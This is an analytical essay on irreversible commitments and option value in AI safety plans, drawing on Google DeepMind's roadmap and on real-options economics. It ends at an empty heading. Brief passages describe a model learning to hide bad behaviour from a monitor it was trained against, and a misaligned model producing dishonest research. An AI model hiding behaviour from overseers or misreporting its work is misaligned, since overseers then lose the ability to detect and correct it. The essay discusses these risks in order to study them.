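# Irreversible early steps and the value of keeping options open in AI safety plans

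## What makes an early step in an AI safety plan irreversible?

An AI safety plan describes how a developer, a government or a group of researchers intends to get from today's AI systems to far more capable ones without a catastrophe. Many of these plans are a series of steps in which a company builds a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), deploys it widely, and then has AI systems do much of the remaining safety research. The final goal is alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its developers intended.

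Each step in a plan depends on conditions that the planners usually can't all check in advance. A downstream assumption is a condition that a later step needs but nobody has tested when an earlier step begins. Some of these assumptions will turn out false, which is often harmless because the planners can switch to another course of action, their fallback. But some steps destroy the fallback, or make returning to it so slow and expensive that nobody would try. Those steps are irreversible commitments, and a plan can contain several of them before anyone seriously tests the assumptions it depends on.

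### Depth-first and breadth-first plans

Michael Dickens's *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) applies two terms from computer science, depth-first and breadth-first, to plans. Both describe ways to search a tree of possibilities. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, while a breadth-first search looks at all the branches near the root before going further down any of them.

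A depth-first plan carries out steps 1, 2 and 3 in order. Step 1 works only if condition A holds, step 2 needs B and step 3 needs C, so the whole plan fails if any condition is false. A breadth-first plan consists of several actions that rest on different conditions. Action X needs A, action Y needs B but not A, and action Z needs C but neither A nor B.

A broad plan can have considerably better odds than a depth-first one. If A, B and C are independent and each is 90% likely, the depth-first plan, which needs all three, succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If a broad plan has three independent alternatives, each with only a 50% chance, they all fail with probability 0.5³, so at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time.

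Dickens thinks the field needs depth-first plans too, but he wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. He says breadth matters most at the root, because most of the probability lies in the first few branches. The broadest plan he knows of is a governance report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which covers four scenarios. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* has some breadth at the far end. Its plan for an imagined developer, Magma, can end with AI systems taking over the work of human researchers or with a long pause coordinated by the frontier developers.

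All of this assumes that the paths don't interfere with each other. One commenter on Dickens's essay liked the idea of publishing many texts about well-behaved AI systems for later models to learn from, because it doesn't interfere with any other strategy. But many steps do. If action X destroys the conditions Y needs to work, a plan that includes both is no more likely to succeed than X alone.

### Eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan

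Dickens applies the idea to the plan of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their example is a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call the document a roadmap, not a solution. When Dickens drafted his essay, shortly after April 2025, he thought this was the best plan from any frontier company. By the time he finished the essay a year later, he was no longer sure where the companies' plans stood.

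He finds eight conditions and says there are many more. Four of the eight concern bootstrapping, in which developers use AI systems they have already aligned to help align the next ones.

| Condition, as Dickens reads the plan | What Shah and colleagues write |
|---|---|
| Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, with no unexpectedly large jumps. | They assume this openly, but relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. They set no limit on speed in calendar time. |
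| Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards. | They expect to see the risks coming, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel. |
| Google, or somebody, can tell which level of capability is dangerous. | They set thresholds by modelling threats, and admit that thresholds can be abstract and will probably shift. |
| Evaluations can draw out dangerous capabilities where these exist. | They call it an open question how much effort testers should put into this. |
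| Developers can align the AI that does the bootstrapping, or can easily spot its misalignment, or don't need it to be aligned. | They describe two lines of defence, but hold that only the first, an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. |
| A future Google will spend enough computing power on alignment research and not on something more profitable. | They expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at similar rates at first, and leave the later balance to future work. |
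| An AI useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's existence. | They propose monitoring and access control to prevent severe harm from a misaligned model. |
| An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment. | They expect each aligned generation to align the next one better than people would, so no single system has to solve everything. |

Dickens's list holds up fairly well against the original plan. Only one of his conditions, gradual progress, is among the five core assumptions that Shah and colleagues state. The other four are that today's methods continue, that AI can pass the human level, that nobody knows the timeline, and that AI research may come to accelerate itself. Dickens mostly inferred his conditions from how the parts of the plan fit together, which is a fair way to read a plan. He could have added that the safeguards against misuse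 assume dangerous capabilities arise in frontier models from central developers. If people could assemble the same capabilities from parts that are easy to reproduce, safeguards on any one part would achieve little.

So much remains untested for decent reasons. Anyone who insisted on testing every assumption first would probably never start. Shah and colleagues also argue that safeguards based on little evidence are more likely to do harm, and that researchers can address a risk far more easily once they know how the capability behind it arises. So they defer the risks they can't yet see clearly, such as the novel ones from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and count on gradual progress to give warning.

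Dickens gives no figures for how likely it is that all eight conditions hold. If each were 90% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of all eight holding would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For that chance to reach 90%, each condition would have to be about 98.7% likely.

The 43% figure depends heavily on treating the eight conditions as independent, which they are not. If each is 90% likely, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail at once, to 90%, if they only ever fail together. Most of the links between these conditions seem to raise the figure. Gradual progress gives developers more time to respond and makes it easier for them to place their danger thresholds and test for hidden capabilities. Suppose gradual progress is 90% likely and, given gradual progress, each of those three other conditions is 97% likely. Then the chance that all four hold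 is 82% instead of 66%, and the figure for all eight rises from 43% to 54%.

The last two rows of the table overlap even more. If an AI can be capable enough to solve alignment but too weak to threaten humanity, then something short of superintelligence can solve alignment, so listing both conditions counts nearly the same risk twice. Dickens partly concedes the general point by saying in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters, and that the number of conditions is a rough guide to it.

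He is, if anything, too generous about built-in alternatives. He praises the condition about the bootstrapping AI because it can be met in three ways. Shah and colleagues do have a second line of defence in monitoring and access control, which should prevent severe harm from a misaligned model. But a model that can do no severe harm may still do poor or dishonest research, and novel research is hard to check. The alternatives therefore work less well for getting the next model aligned than for preventing disasters.

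Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, rejects a larger part of this kind of reading in *rohinmshah's shortform*. He denies that the company's plan is to have AI systems do its alignment work, and the paper does describe automation as a way to speed up research, not as the primary aim. Without the four conditions on bootstrapping, four remain, and at 90% each, all four hold 66% of the time. The bootstrapping conditions could still matter, though, because Shah and his co-authors expect bootstrapping to be a key part of safety if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

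Shah also doubts that it makes sense to "have a plan" in the way his critics want. He writes that his own approach is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. On this view, a false condition is only a reason to revise. One person who replied to him found this an extremely vague roadmap, and perhaps it is, but the main difficulty is that revision has to remain possible. Shah grants that at some point a safety method must transfer from AI systems that could not take over to systems that could, and that developers need to have dealt with the problems by then.

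### Failing with a fallback and failing without one

Dickens's count treats every false condition alike: the plan fails. What happens next depends on what the earlier steps have left standing.

Shah and colleagues' approach, for example, rests on the present AI paradigm, which combines large amounts of computing power and data with learning and search. If progress under this paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also recede, and they expect their approach to fail "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm displaced the present one, they would have to rethink the approach fundamentally, and their alternatives would depend on whether anyone had continued other lines of research. They consider a few of these, including formal methods, worth a long-term bet, but leave them outside the approach they describe.

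The harm from missing a dangerous capability depends partly on how the company has released the model. Suppose a company tests a model and finds nothing dangerous, but somebody later discovers a better way to draw out what the model can do and proves the company wrong. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by giving models tools and having them reason step by step, among other techniques. If the model is still inside the company, the company can add safeguards or shelve it. If customers already use the model over the internet, the company can restrict access, though some people may have exploited the new capability by then and the paying customers will object. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can no longer restrict access because anyone may hold a copy, and a little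 further training strips out the safeguards.

The testing was equally wrong in all three cases. They differ in what the company had done before it found out.

If a step would remove the fallback, planners need to check the assumption beforehand, without taking the step. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Shah and colleagues use this case to argue against waiting to observe a harm when it would be severe. They also admit that deep learning science can't yet offer comparable guarantees. Developers have to rely on stress tests, in which a team tries hard to break a safeguard and gains some confidence in it if they can't.

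### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Between the shelved model and the published one lies a whole range. Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-Reverse Decisions Destroy Option Value*, define the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as the inverse of the direct cost of getting back:

reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of returning from B to A)

The direct cost is the cost of the switch itself, such as the cost of demolishing buildings and replanting trees to turn a developed national park back into wilderness. It excludes the taxes that the displaced businesses would have paid. If no return is possible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. Their simplest example is a white cloth, which anyone can dye black at any time but which takes far more work to make white again, so the owner of a white cloth can, in practice, choose either colour.

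Schubert and Garfinkel wrote about the effective altruism movement's strategy for doing good as effectively as possible, but some of their observations apply to AI at least as well. Hard-to-reverse steps tend to be ones that nobody in the group has taken before, so people know least about the steps they can't take back. A group also becomes more likely to have taken such a step as time passes, because it can't undo the step afterwards. If the chance of taking it is always at least 5% a year, the probability that the group has done so is at least 64% after 20 years and 92% after 50. If any single member can take the step alone, a larger group will tend to take it sooner.

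Michael Aird (2023), in *Adding Important Nuances to "Preserve Option Value" Arguments*, considers the slightly different question of how much of an action's effect would remain if the people behind it changed their minds. The effect may fade once they stop sustaining it, or they may actively undo it. He thinks the fading usually matters more. For example, if campaigners make an issue prominent among politicians, then regret it and stop, other business may push the issue back down the agenda. Or the issue may stay prominent but would have become so a few years later anyway, in which case the campaign only made this happen sooner.

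The two measures can disagree. A company that publishes a powerful training method can't recall it, so on Schubert and Garfinkel's definition the step has a reversibility of zero. If rivals would have found the method within a year, then on Aird's measure much of the effect has gone once that year is over. Both measures are useful, but for the question of whether a fallback still exists, only the state of the world counts. A plan that needed the method to stay secret is finished, whoever let it out. Cost alone also leaves out time: a return that is cheap but takes two years is no help to someone who has six months. (What an open option is worth is a further calculation, and the answer can be nothing at all, for instance when the planner has no prospect of learning anything more.)

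### What blocks the way back

Published or stolen model weights are the clearest case of physical irreversibility, because the developer can't recall copies held on machines it doesn't control.

An early step is economically irreversible when it makes going back unattractive, though still possible. Shah and colleagues expect the present paradigm to last, partly because so much capital and expertise are already invested in it and because its continued progress gives investors less reason to fund anything else. A developer that later came to prefer a safer paradigm could switch, but it would start far behind and have to pay to catch up while its competitors carried on as before.

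An early step can also be hard to reverse politically. Aird lists partisanship among the risks of discussing an important issue publicly. If one party in a country made AI safety its own cause, the other might come to oppose safety laws for that reason alone, and advocates could not make the issue neutral again just by asking. Parties do change their positions, so political irreversibility is seldom complete, but a plan that needs votes from both parties next year can't wait for that to happen.

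Epistemic irreversibility is the loss of a means of finding something out. For example, developers can run a monitor that watches a model for bad behaviour, then train the model on the monitor's verdicts to make that behaviour rarer. Shah and colleagues advise caution here, since the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. If it does, the monitor's failure to flag anything becomes weak evidence that the model is behaving well. A company that kept an earlier copy of the model could easily go back to it, so the step is highly reversible by the cost definition. But the company may never go back, because the training has removed the warning that would have given it a reason to.

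### Acting on a doubtful assumption

People can miss a weak assumption even when it is in plain view. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2024) describes an informal exercise with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn how a level works by trying things in it. Raemon asked participants to write out a complete plan first, give each step a probability, and aim to succeed on the first attempt.

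Three fairly junior alignment researchers did this, one at a time. Each looked at the level and decided that it was basically impossible unless some assumption held that they didn't really believe. Each then rated that assumption about 70% likely, acted on it, and found that it was false. They restarted and repeated this twice more with other doubtful assumptions, again rating each about 70% likely, though one of them came down to 60% at some point. All nine predictions were wrong. If the estimates had been sound and independent, the chance of nine misses in a row would have been two or three in 100,000.

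This anecdote is weak evidence because it involves only three people playing one game full of deliberately strange rules, has no comparison group, and relies on the organiser's own account. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them produced a correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success.

A commenter on the post also pointed out that this reasoning is less foolish in a puzzle than it looks. The level certainly has a solution, so if every other route is ruled out, the one remaining assumption must be true. The participants' mistake was to think they had ruled out every other route. People who plan for advanced AI can make the same mistake, and they have no guarantee that a solution exists, so moving from "otherwise it's impossible" to "70% likely" is even less justified for them.

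## How much is an open option worth, and when is it worth nothing?

The players in Raemon's puzzle exercise could restart the level when an assumption they had rated 70% likely proved false. A developer that takes an irreversible step on an equally doubtful assumption cannot restart, so it should be willing to give something up to find out first whether the assumption is true. Economists worked out how much in the 1970s, mostly with wild land in mind, but their calculation does not depend on the decision being about land.

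Schubert and Garfinkel define option value as the expected value of having a choice available later. For example, someone who isn't sure they will ever visit Sequoia National Park can still sensibly support a tax to maintain it, because they might want to go one day. Quasi-option value is a narrower idea. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

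### Two periods and one irreversible choice

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, asked how to decide whether to develop land when development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, which has two periods. The planner can develop the land in the first period, or wait and decide in the second, when they will know what each choice would bring.

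Write 0 for wild land and 1 for developed land. B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on an unknown quantity θ. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything θ might turn out to be, weighted by probability. Developing now is then worth

V(develop now) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

A planner who leaves the land wild and learns θ before deciding again can expect

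V(wait and learn) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Here the planner sees θ and then picks the better course. A planner who expects to learn nothing has to pick one course for every case in advance, so the maximum moves outside the expectation:

V(wait without learning) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two kinds of waiting:

QOV = V(wait and learn) − V(wait without learning)

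It can't be negative, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Nor does it depend on disliking risk. (In this it differs from an older concept of option value, which rested on risk aversion and could come out below zero. That is why Arrow and Fisher added the "quasi".)

Fisher admits that replacing unknown benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it. The mistake always favours development, because an analyst who ignores learning undervalues waiting but values developing now correctly. Once the land is developed, no decision is left that information could improve.

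### Why a positive expected value is not enough

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The ordinary rule is to invest whenever the net present value is positive, meaning that the expected returns, discounted for the time until they arrive, exceed the cost. Their real-options rule is stricter when an investment is irreversible and the firm can postpone it, because investing now must be worth at least as much as waiting and deciding with better information.

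Fisher explains the rule with a factory that makes one widget per period forever. The price of widgets changes once, in the next period, and then stays fixed. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, the interest rate is 10%, and a widget sells for 100 today and will sell for either 150 or 50 after the change, with equal probability. Building now brings in 100 immediately and an expected 100 in every later period. This income is worth 1,100 today, so the firm gains 100 on average after paying for the factory.

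If the firm waits one period, it builds only if the price has gone up, paying 1,000 for a factory worth 1,650. A 50% chance of gaining 650 one period from now is worth about 295 today, so the firm should wait, even though building now would make money on average. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than about 642, and at that cost the expected gain would be about 458.

Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to make an irreversible investment to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Anyone who uses the option early gets the share but gives up the chance to see where its price goes before deciding whether to buy.

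### A worked example with a 70% assumption

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, assuming outsiders won't be able to do serious harm with the model. The assumption is 70% likely to hold. In arbitrary units, publishing yields 100 if the assumption holds and loses 200 if it fails, while keeping the weights private counts as zero.

The developer could also wait and test the assumption. Suppose waiting reduces the gain by a tenth, so that publishing later yields 90 if it succeeds and still loses 200 if it causes harm.

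| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the false cases and gives no false alarms | 0.7 × 90 − 0.15 × 200 | 33 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 200 | 3 |

The developer should publish now under the ordinary rule, because 10 is more than zero, but it should wait for either test under the real-options rule.

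The perfect test raises the value of waiting from 3 to 63. The value of learning, called the quasi-option value, is therefore 60, which equals the expected loss that the test prevents (30% of 200). Delay on its own lowers the value by 7, from 10 to 3, so the net gain from postponing is 60 − 7 = 53.

Economists took a while to distinguish the 60 from the 53. Fisher offered a proof that Arrow and Fisher's value was the same as Dixit and Pindyck's. Mensink and Requate showed that the two differ in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005). Dixit and Pindyck's value has two parts, the value of new information and the value of postponement itself, which is unrelated to uncertainty. The terms that Fisher cancels in his proof cancel only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning. In the example it wouldn't be, since 3 is less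 than 10, so the two values differ by the 7 lost by waiting.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning to someone who postpones, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value as the net value of postponing to someone who will learn. The perfect test is worth 53 to a developer that would otherwise publish today, and 60 to one that has to wait anyway, perhaps for a regulator.

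Confusing the value of learning with the whole value of waiting can lead to the wrong decision. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so doing it now is worth 1 on average. If waiting shrinks both the cost and the payoff by a tenth, then waiting is worth 0.9 if the planner learns nothing and 1.35 if the planner learns the payoff before deciding. The learning is worth only 0.45, less than the 1 from acting now, but waiting is still better because the postponed project keeps most of its value. The planner therefore has to compare the value of acting now with the whole value of waiting. In this example, acting now becomes the better choice once waiting shrinks the cost and payoff by more than a third.

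Acting now can require much more confidence under the real-options rule than under the ordinary rule. In the publishing example, the ordinary rule favours publishing if the assumption is more than 67% likely to be true. If a perfect test is available, publishing now is right only if the assumption is more than 95% likely. With the test that catches half the false cases, the threshold is 91%.

A test doesn't have to be very good to be worth waiting for. If the assumption is 70% likely to be true, a test without false alarms needs to catch only about 12% of the cases where it is false. The test that catches half of those cases is still worth waiting for if it also wrongly flags a third of the safe models as unsafe. If it has no false alarms, it is worth waiting for unless the delay reduces the gain by more than 43%. For a perfect test, that limit is 86%.

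With these figures, waiting is much better than publishing now because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. If the loss were 20 instead of 200, publishing now would be worth 64 and waiting for a perfect test would be worth 63, so the developer should publish without waiting.

Larger stakes on both sides make waiting more attractive even when the expected value of acting now stays the same. If publishing gains 130 or loses 270, publishing now is still worth 10, but waiting for a perfect test is worth about 82. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a similar result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, greater uncertainty about future AI, with the same average, raises the value of both waiting and running a small pilot but leaves the value of full deployment unchanged. A pilot beats plain waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more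 than the pilot costs. Tewari, an investor, leaves out competition between firms and considers buying AI, not releasing it.

Expected-value reasoning can handle irreversible steps. The 63 is itself an expected value, calculated by planning two periods ahead. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) argues that ordinary expected-value optimisation has a structural bias towards committing too early, because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation. That is a fair criticism of one-shot calculations, but it doesn't apply to two-period planning.

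### Why the order of the steps matters

A plan with several steps usually gives the developer some choice about which conditions to test before doing anything irreversible. For example, a plan might have three steps, each depending on a different condition that is 80% likely to hold, independently of the others. The developer learns whether a condition holds by taking the step that depends on it, and only one step is irreversible. If a condition proves false before that step, the developer turns to its fallback, but if one proves false at that step or later, the loss is permanent.

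| Position of the irreversible step | Success | Fallback | Unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.2% | 0% | 48.8% |
| Second | 51.2% | 20% | 28.8% |
| Last | 51.2% | 36% | 12.8% |

The plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% in any order, because it needs all three conditions. The order only affects what happens when it fails. If the irreversible step comes last, the developer reaches it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and then fails one time in five, so the probability of reaching it and then failing is 12.8%.

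With the payoffs from the publishing example (100 for success, −200 for an unrecoverable loss and zero for the fallback), the plan is worth about −46 if the irreversible step comes first and about 26 if it comes last. So the plan is worth starting only if the irreversible step comes last. Even if testing first used up a tenth of the gain, the plan would be worth about 20.

The benefit shrinks if the early steps are poor tests. Suppose each of the two reversible steps reveals a false condition only half the time. Even with the irreversible step last, the chance of unrecoverable loss rises from 12.8% to 29.8%, because the developer sometimes takes that step without knowing that an earlier condition is false.

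So far the conditions have been independent, but their failures may well share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has misunderstood how its models work, and that all three conditions then fail. Otherwise each condition independently has about an 89% chance of holding, which keeps its overall probability at 80%. The plan now has a 63% chance of success. The chance of unrecoverable loss is 37% if the irreversible step comes first and 8% if it comes last.

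Correlation of this kind makes the early steps more informative. If the first two tests pass, the third condition is now 89% likely to hold instead of 80%, since the developer has probably not misunderstood its models. In the extreme case, where the three conditions always hold or fail together, the first test shows whether all three hold. Committing first then leads to unrecoverable loss 20% of the time, while committing last never does.

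Conditions can also be negatively correlated. If no two of them ever fail together, passing the first two tests should make the developer less confident about the third condition, whose probability of holding falls from 80% to 67%. Testing first still helps a great deal, because the chance of unrecoverable loss is 60% with the irreversible step first and 20% with it last.

The fallback may fail for the same reason as the plan. In the case with a 10% chance of misunderstanding, the developer ends in its fallback 29% of the time, and the misunderstanding accounts for 10 of those 29 percentage points. If the fallback also needs the developer to understand its models, it fails in those cases too, and the chance of an unrecoverable loss rises from 8% to 18%. So a fallback, like each path in a breadth-first plan, needs to depend on conditions of its own.

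Developers can't always choose whether to learn or deploy first, because some conditions come to light only after a system is in wide use. Whether they would learn more by going ahead than by waiting is a separate question.

### When an open option is worth nothing

Schubert and Garfinkel point out that reversibility is useless to someone who already knows how good each strategy is or who has no way of learning more. In the publishing example, a developer that waits without any test ends up with 3 instead of 10.

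New information must also be able to change the decision. Suppose publishing would still yield 20 if the assumption failed. The developer would then publish regardless of the test result, so the quasi-option value is zero and waiting only delays the gain.

A result that could change the decision may still fail to do so, because nobody acts on it. Suppose the test is perfect, but the developer holds the model back in only a fraction a of the cases in which the test shows the assumption to be false. The value of waiting is then

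3 + 60a

A developer that overrides nine out of ten bad results gets 9 from waiting, which is less than the 10 from publishing now. The same formula applies to a test that catches only a fraction of the false cases. If both problems occur, the fractions multiply, so a developer's willingness to stop matters as much as the quality of its tests. For example, if the test catches half the false cases and the developer acts on half of those, waiting is worth 3 + 60 × 0.25 = 18.

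Adner and Levinthal argued in 2004, as Tewari reports, that a series of decisions is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. If a company says it will decide about a release after an evaluation, but has already promised customers a date, it may have no option.

The fallback must also be better than the disaster. The example gives keeping the weights private a value of zero. If that value were −100, the perfect test would be worth 30 instead of 60. At −200 the test would be worth nothing, because stopping would be as bad as the disaster. People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who thinks that giving up a technology would itself be a catastrophe will see little point in testing whether it is safe.

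An option can also expire before anyone uses it, for instance if a rival takes the step first.

When postponing has no net value, Traeger explains, the planner goes back to the ordinary rule of going ahead if the expected value is positive and dropping the project if it is negative. An option that is worth nothing is therefore not necessarily a reason to commit. If the assumption were only 60% likely, publishing now would be worth −20, and a developer with no prospect of learning more should not publish.

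One commenter on Schubert and Garfinkel's essay agreed with an earlier objection that the idea is true but tautological. In one sense it is, because an option that is free to keep can't make anyone worse off. But the size of the benefit isn't true by definition, and in the publishing example it ranges from 60 down to nothing, depending on the test and on whether anyone acts on it. The same commenter worried that people would be too afraid of irreversibility to spend new money while it could do a lot of good, which in the example would mean counting the 60 and ignoring the 7.

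### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing steps, and for benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the step. Many choices, such as how much of a possibly harmful substance to use, fit neither description. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose how much of the land to develop. In such cases the prospect of learning more can be a reason to take a larger step now.

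*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition for how better information changes the best first step. Let x be the size of the first step, and let J(x, π) be the expected value of the best later decision, given x and the planner's beliefs π at that time. The slope of J with respect to x measures how a slightly larger first step would change that expected value. Better information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged if this slope is a concave function of the beliefs (one that bends downwards), and makes it larger or leaves it unchanged if the slope is convex (bends upwards).

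Better information moves the planner's later beliefs further apart, towards certainty in one direction or the other. If the benefit of a larger first step, as a function of those beliefs, bends downwards, then spreading the beliefs out lowers the average benefit, and the planner should take a smaller first step.

In one of Epstein's cases, a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they can't, it buys more, presumably because a firm without machines couldn't take advantage of a high price. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the firm that buys more is still keeping its options open. They measure flexibility by how close the first choice comes to the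 level that leaves the most freedom later, which isn't always zero. Similarly, an AI developer might keep more options open by building strong security early than by putting off the expense.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied Epstein's condition to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a well-known version of it, by which uncertainty about serious and irreversible damage is no excuse for postponing cost-effective prevention. Their example is a product that may turn out to be toxic. People consume an amount c₁ of it now and c₂ later, and a share δ of what they consume now stays harmful. The total damage is

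x(δc₁ + c₂)

where x is the unknown toxicity. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk, but in one of them scientists will learn more about x before the second period. They ask whether that society should consume less now.

The society that will learn more has reasons both to consume more now and to consume less. It can adjust its later consumption to the facts, so it has less need to make sacrifices before it knows whether they are necessary. But its later consumption will also depend more heavily on what the scientists find. That makes its future riskier as seen from today, and people often prepare for a riskier future by consuming less now.

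The balance depends on how people value consumption. If v is the utility that people get from consumption and v′, v″ and v‴ are its first three derivatives, the prospect of learning leads to less consumption now only if

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left-hand side is prudence, which measures how strongly people save when future income becomes riskier. The fraction on the right is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike risk. For a standard family of utility functions, v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. If γ is 2, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the product now.

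Narain and colleagues reply that conditions like this are sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right where they fail. Their objection is sound when the slope in Epstein's theorem is neither concave nor convex. But Gollier and colleagues show that the slope is convex when γ is above 1, and Epstein's theorem implies that learning never reduces early consumption in that case. The three critics seem to have moved closer to this view in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005). They still hold that the prospect of learning favours flexibility more widely than most economists recognise, but they find an exception when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In the standard family, these are the people with a high γ.

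Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing step, so Arrow and Fisher's simpler result applies. Gollier and colleagues' result matters more for decisions about pace and scale, if early use adds to later harm. Even there, a society may have good reasons to hold back, such as high expected damage, but the prospect of learning more isn't always one of them.

### Irreversibility on both sides

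Precaution can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues quote Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), which points out that someone who invests in pollution control and then learns that pollution does little damage can't immediately get rid of the equipment. The OECD makes the same point about any equipment with only one use. Fishing fleets are a common example.

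The case for waiting also applies to a precaution whose cost can't be recovered. Suppose a safeguard costs 40, with no refund, and would prevent a loss of 200 that has a 30% chance of occurring. Buying it now has an expected value of 0.3 × 200 − 40 = 20. If the developer can first find out whether the danger is real, and buys the safeguard only if it is, the expected value is 0.3 × (200 − 40) = 48. Under the real-options rule, the developer should therefore wait, which means going without protection for a while.

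That plan is flawed because the harm may occur before the developer has the answer. If a real danger has a 50% chance of striking during the wait, waiting is worth only 24, still slightly more than the 20 from buying the safeguard now. Above 58%, the developer should buy now.

In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the same difficulty in climate policy, in a passage that Gollier and colleagues quote. If countries cut emissions quickly, they may scrap equipment early and later learn that they didn't need to. If they delay, they may have to cut faster later and scrap newer equipment early.

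A developer that waits before publishing a model may also have to spend money it can't get back, for instance on securing the weights. Suppose this costs 30. Waiting for a perfect test is then worth 33, still more than the 10 from publishing now. Waiting for the test that catches half the false cases is worth only 3, so the developer would do better to publish now.

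## What does building frontier models rule out later?

The publishing example began with a finished model and assigned a value of zero to keeping it private, as if building the model had ruled out no later options. That is nearly true of the model itself. A company that dislikes a model it has trained can lock the weights away or delete them within minutes, without anyone else's consent. Few steps in AI development are more reversible by Schubert and Garfinkel's definition.

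Deleting a frontier model's weights doesn't undo what happened while they existed. The company's researchers still know how to train such a model. Rivals may have heard about it and sped up, a thief may already have a copy, and the investors who paid for it expect a better one next year.

### Discoveries made before release

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The researchers found them "while testing unreleased models", according to the joint statement quoted in Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and that they see no immediate threat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws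 'have always existed'*, adds that the companies will not publish their methods and will switch their own systems by mid-2027.

Deleting both models would not restore the earlier situation, because the researchers would still know what they found, and everyone who reads the news would still know that such a discovery is possible. Keeping the methods secret should slow other people down, but two companies made the discovery independently, so a third with a comparable model probably could too.

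The only way to restore security is to replace the vulnerable encryption with newer standards, which are based on different mathematics. The companies can't do this alone, because everyone who runs an affected system has to switch. Switching also doesn't protect any message that somebody already copied in its old encrypted form and kept.

These weaknesses already existed when the models found them, so somebody might have discovered them a few years later anyway. On Aird's measure of how much of an effect would have happened regardless, the models may only have brought the discovery forward.

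Knowledge of how to build a capable model spreads in a similar way, but building one takes more than knowledge. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, makes this point about the atomic bomb in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He doubts that the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein could have kept the idea secret. But they did influence whether the US government made building the bomb a priority, and a large industrial project doesn't start just because the idea exists.

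Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that frontier AI also needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Governments that control parts of that chain could therefore slow the use of a method long after it has leaked, but they would have to agree to do this together, and a single developer can't make them.

### How quickly others catch up

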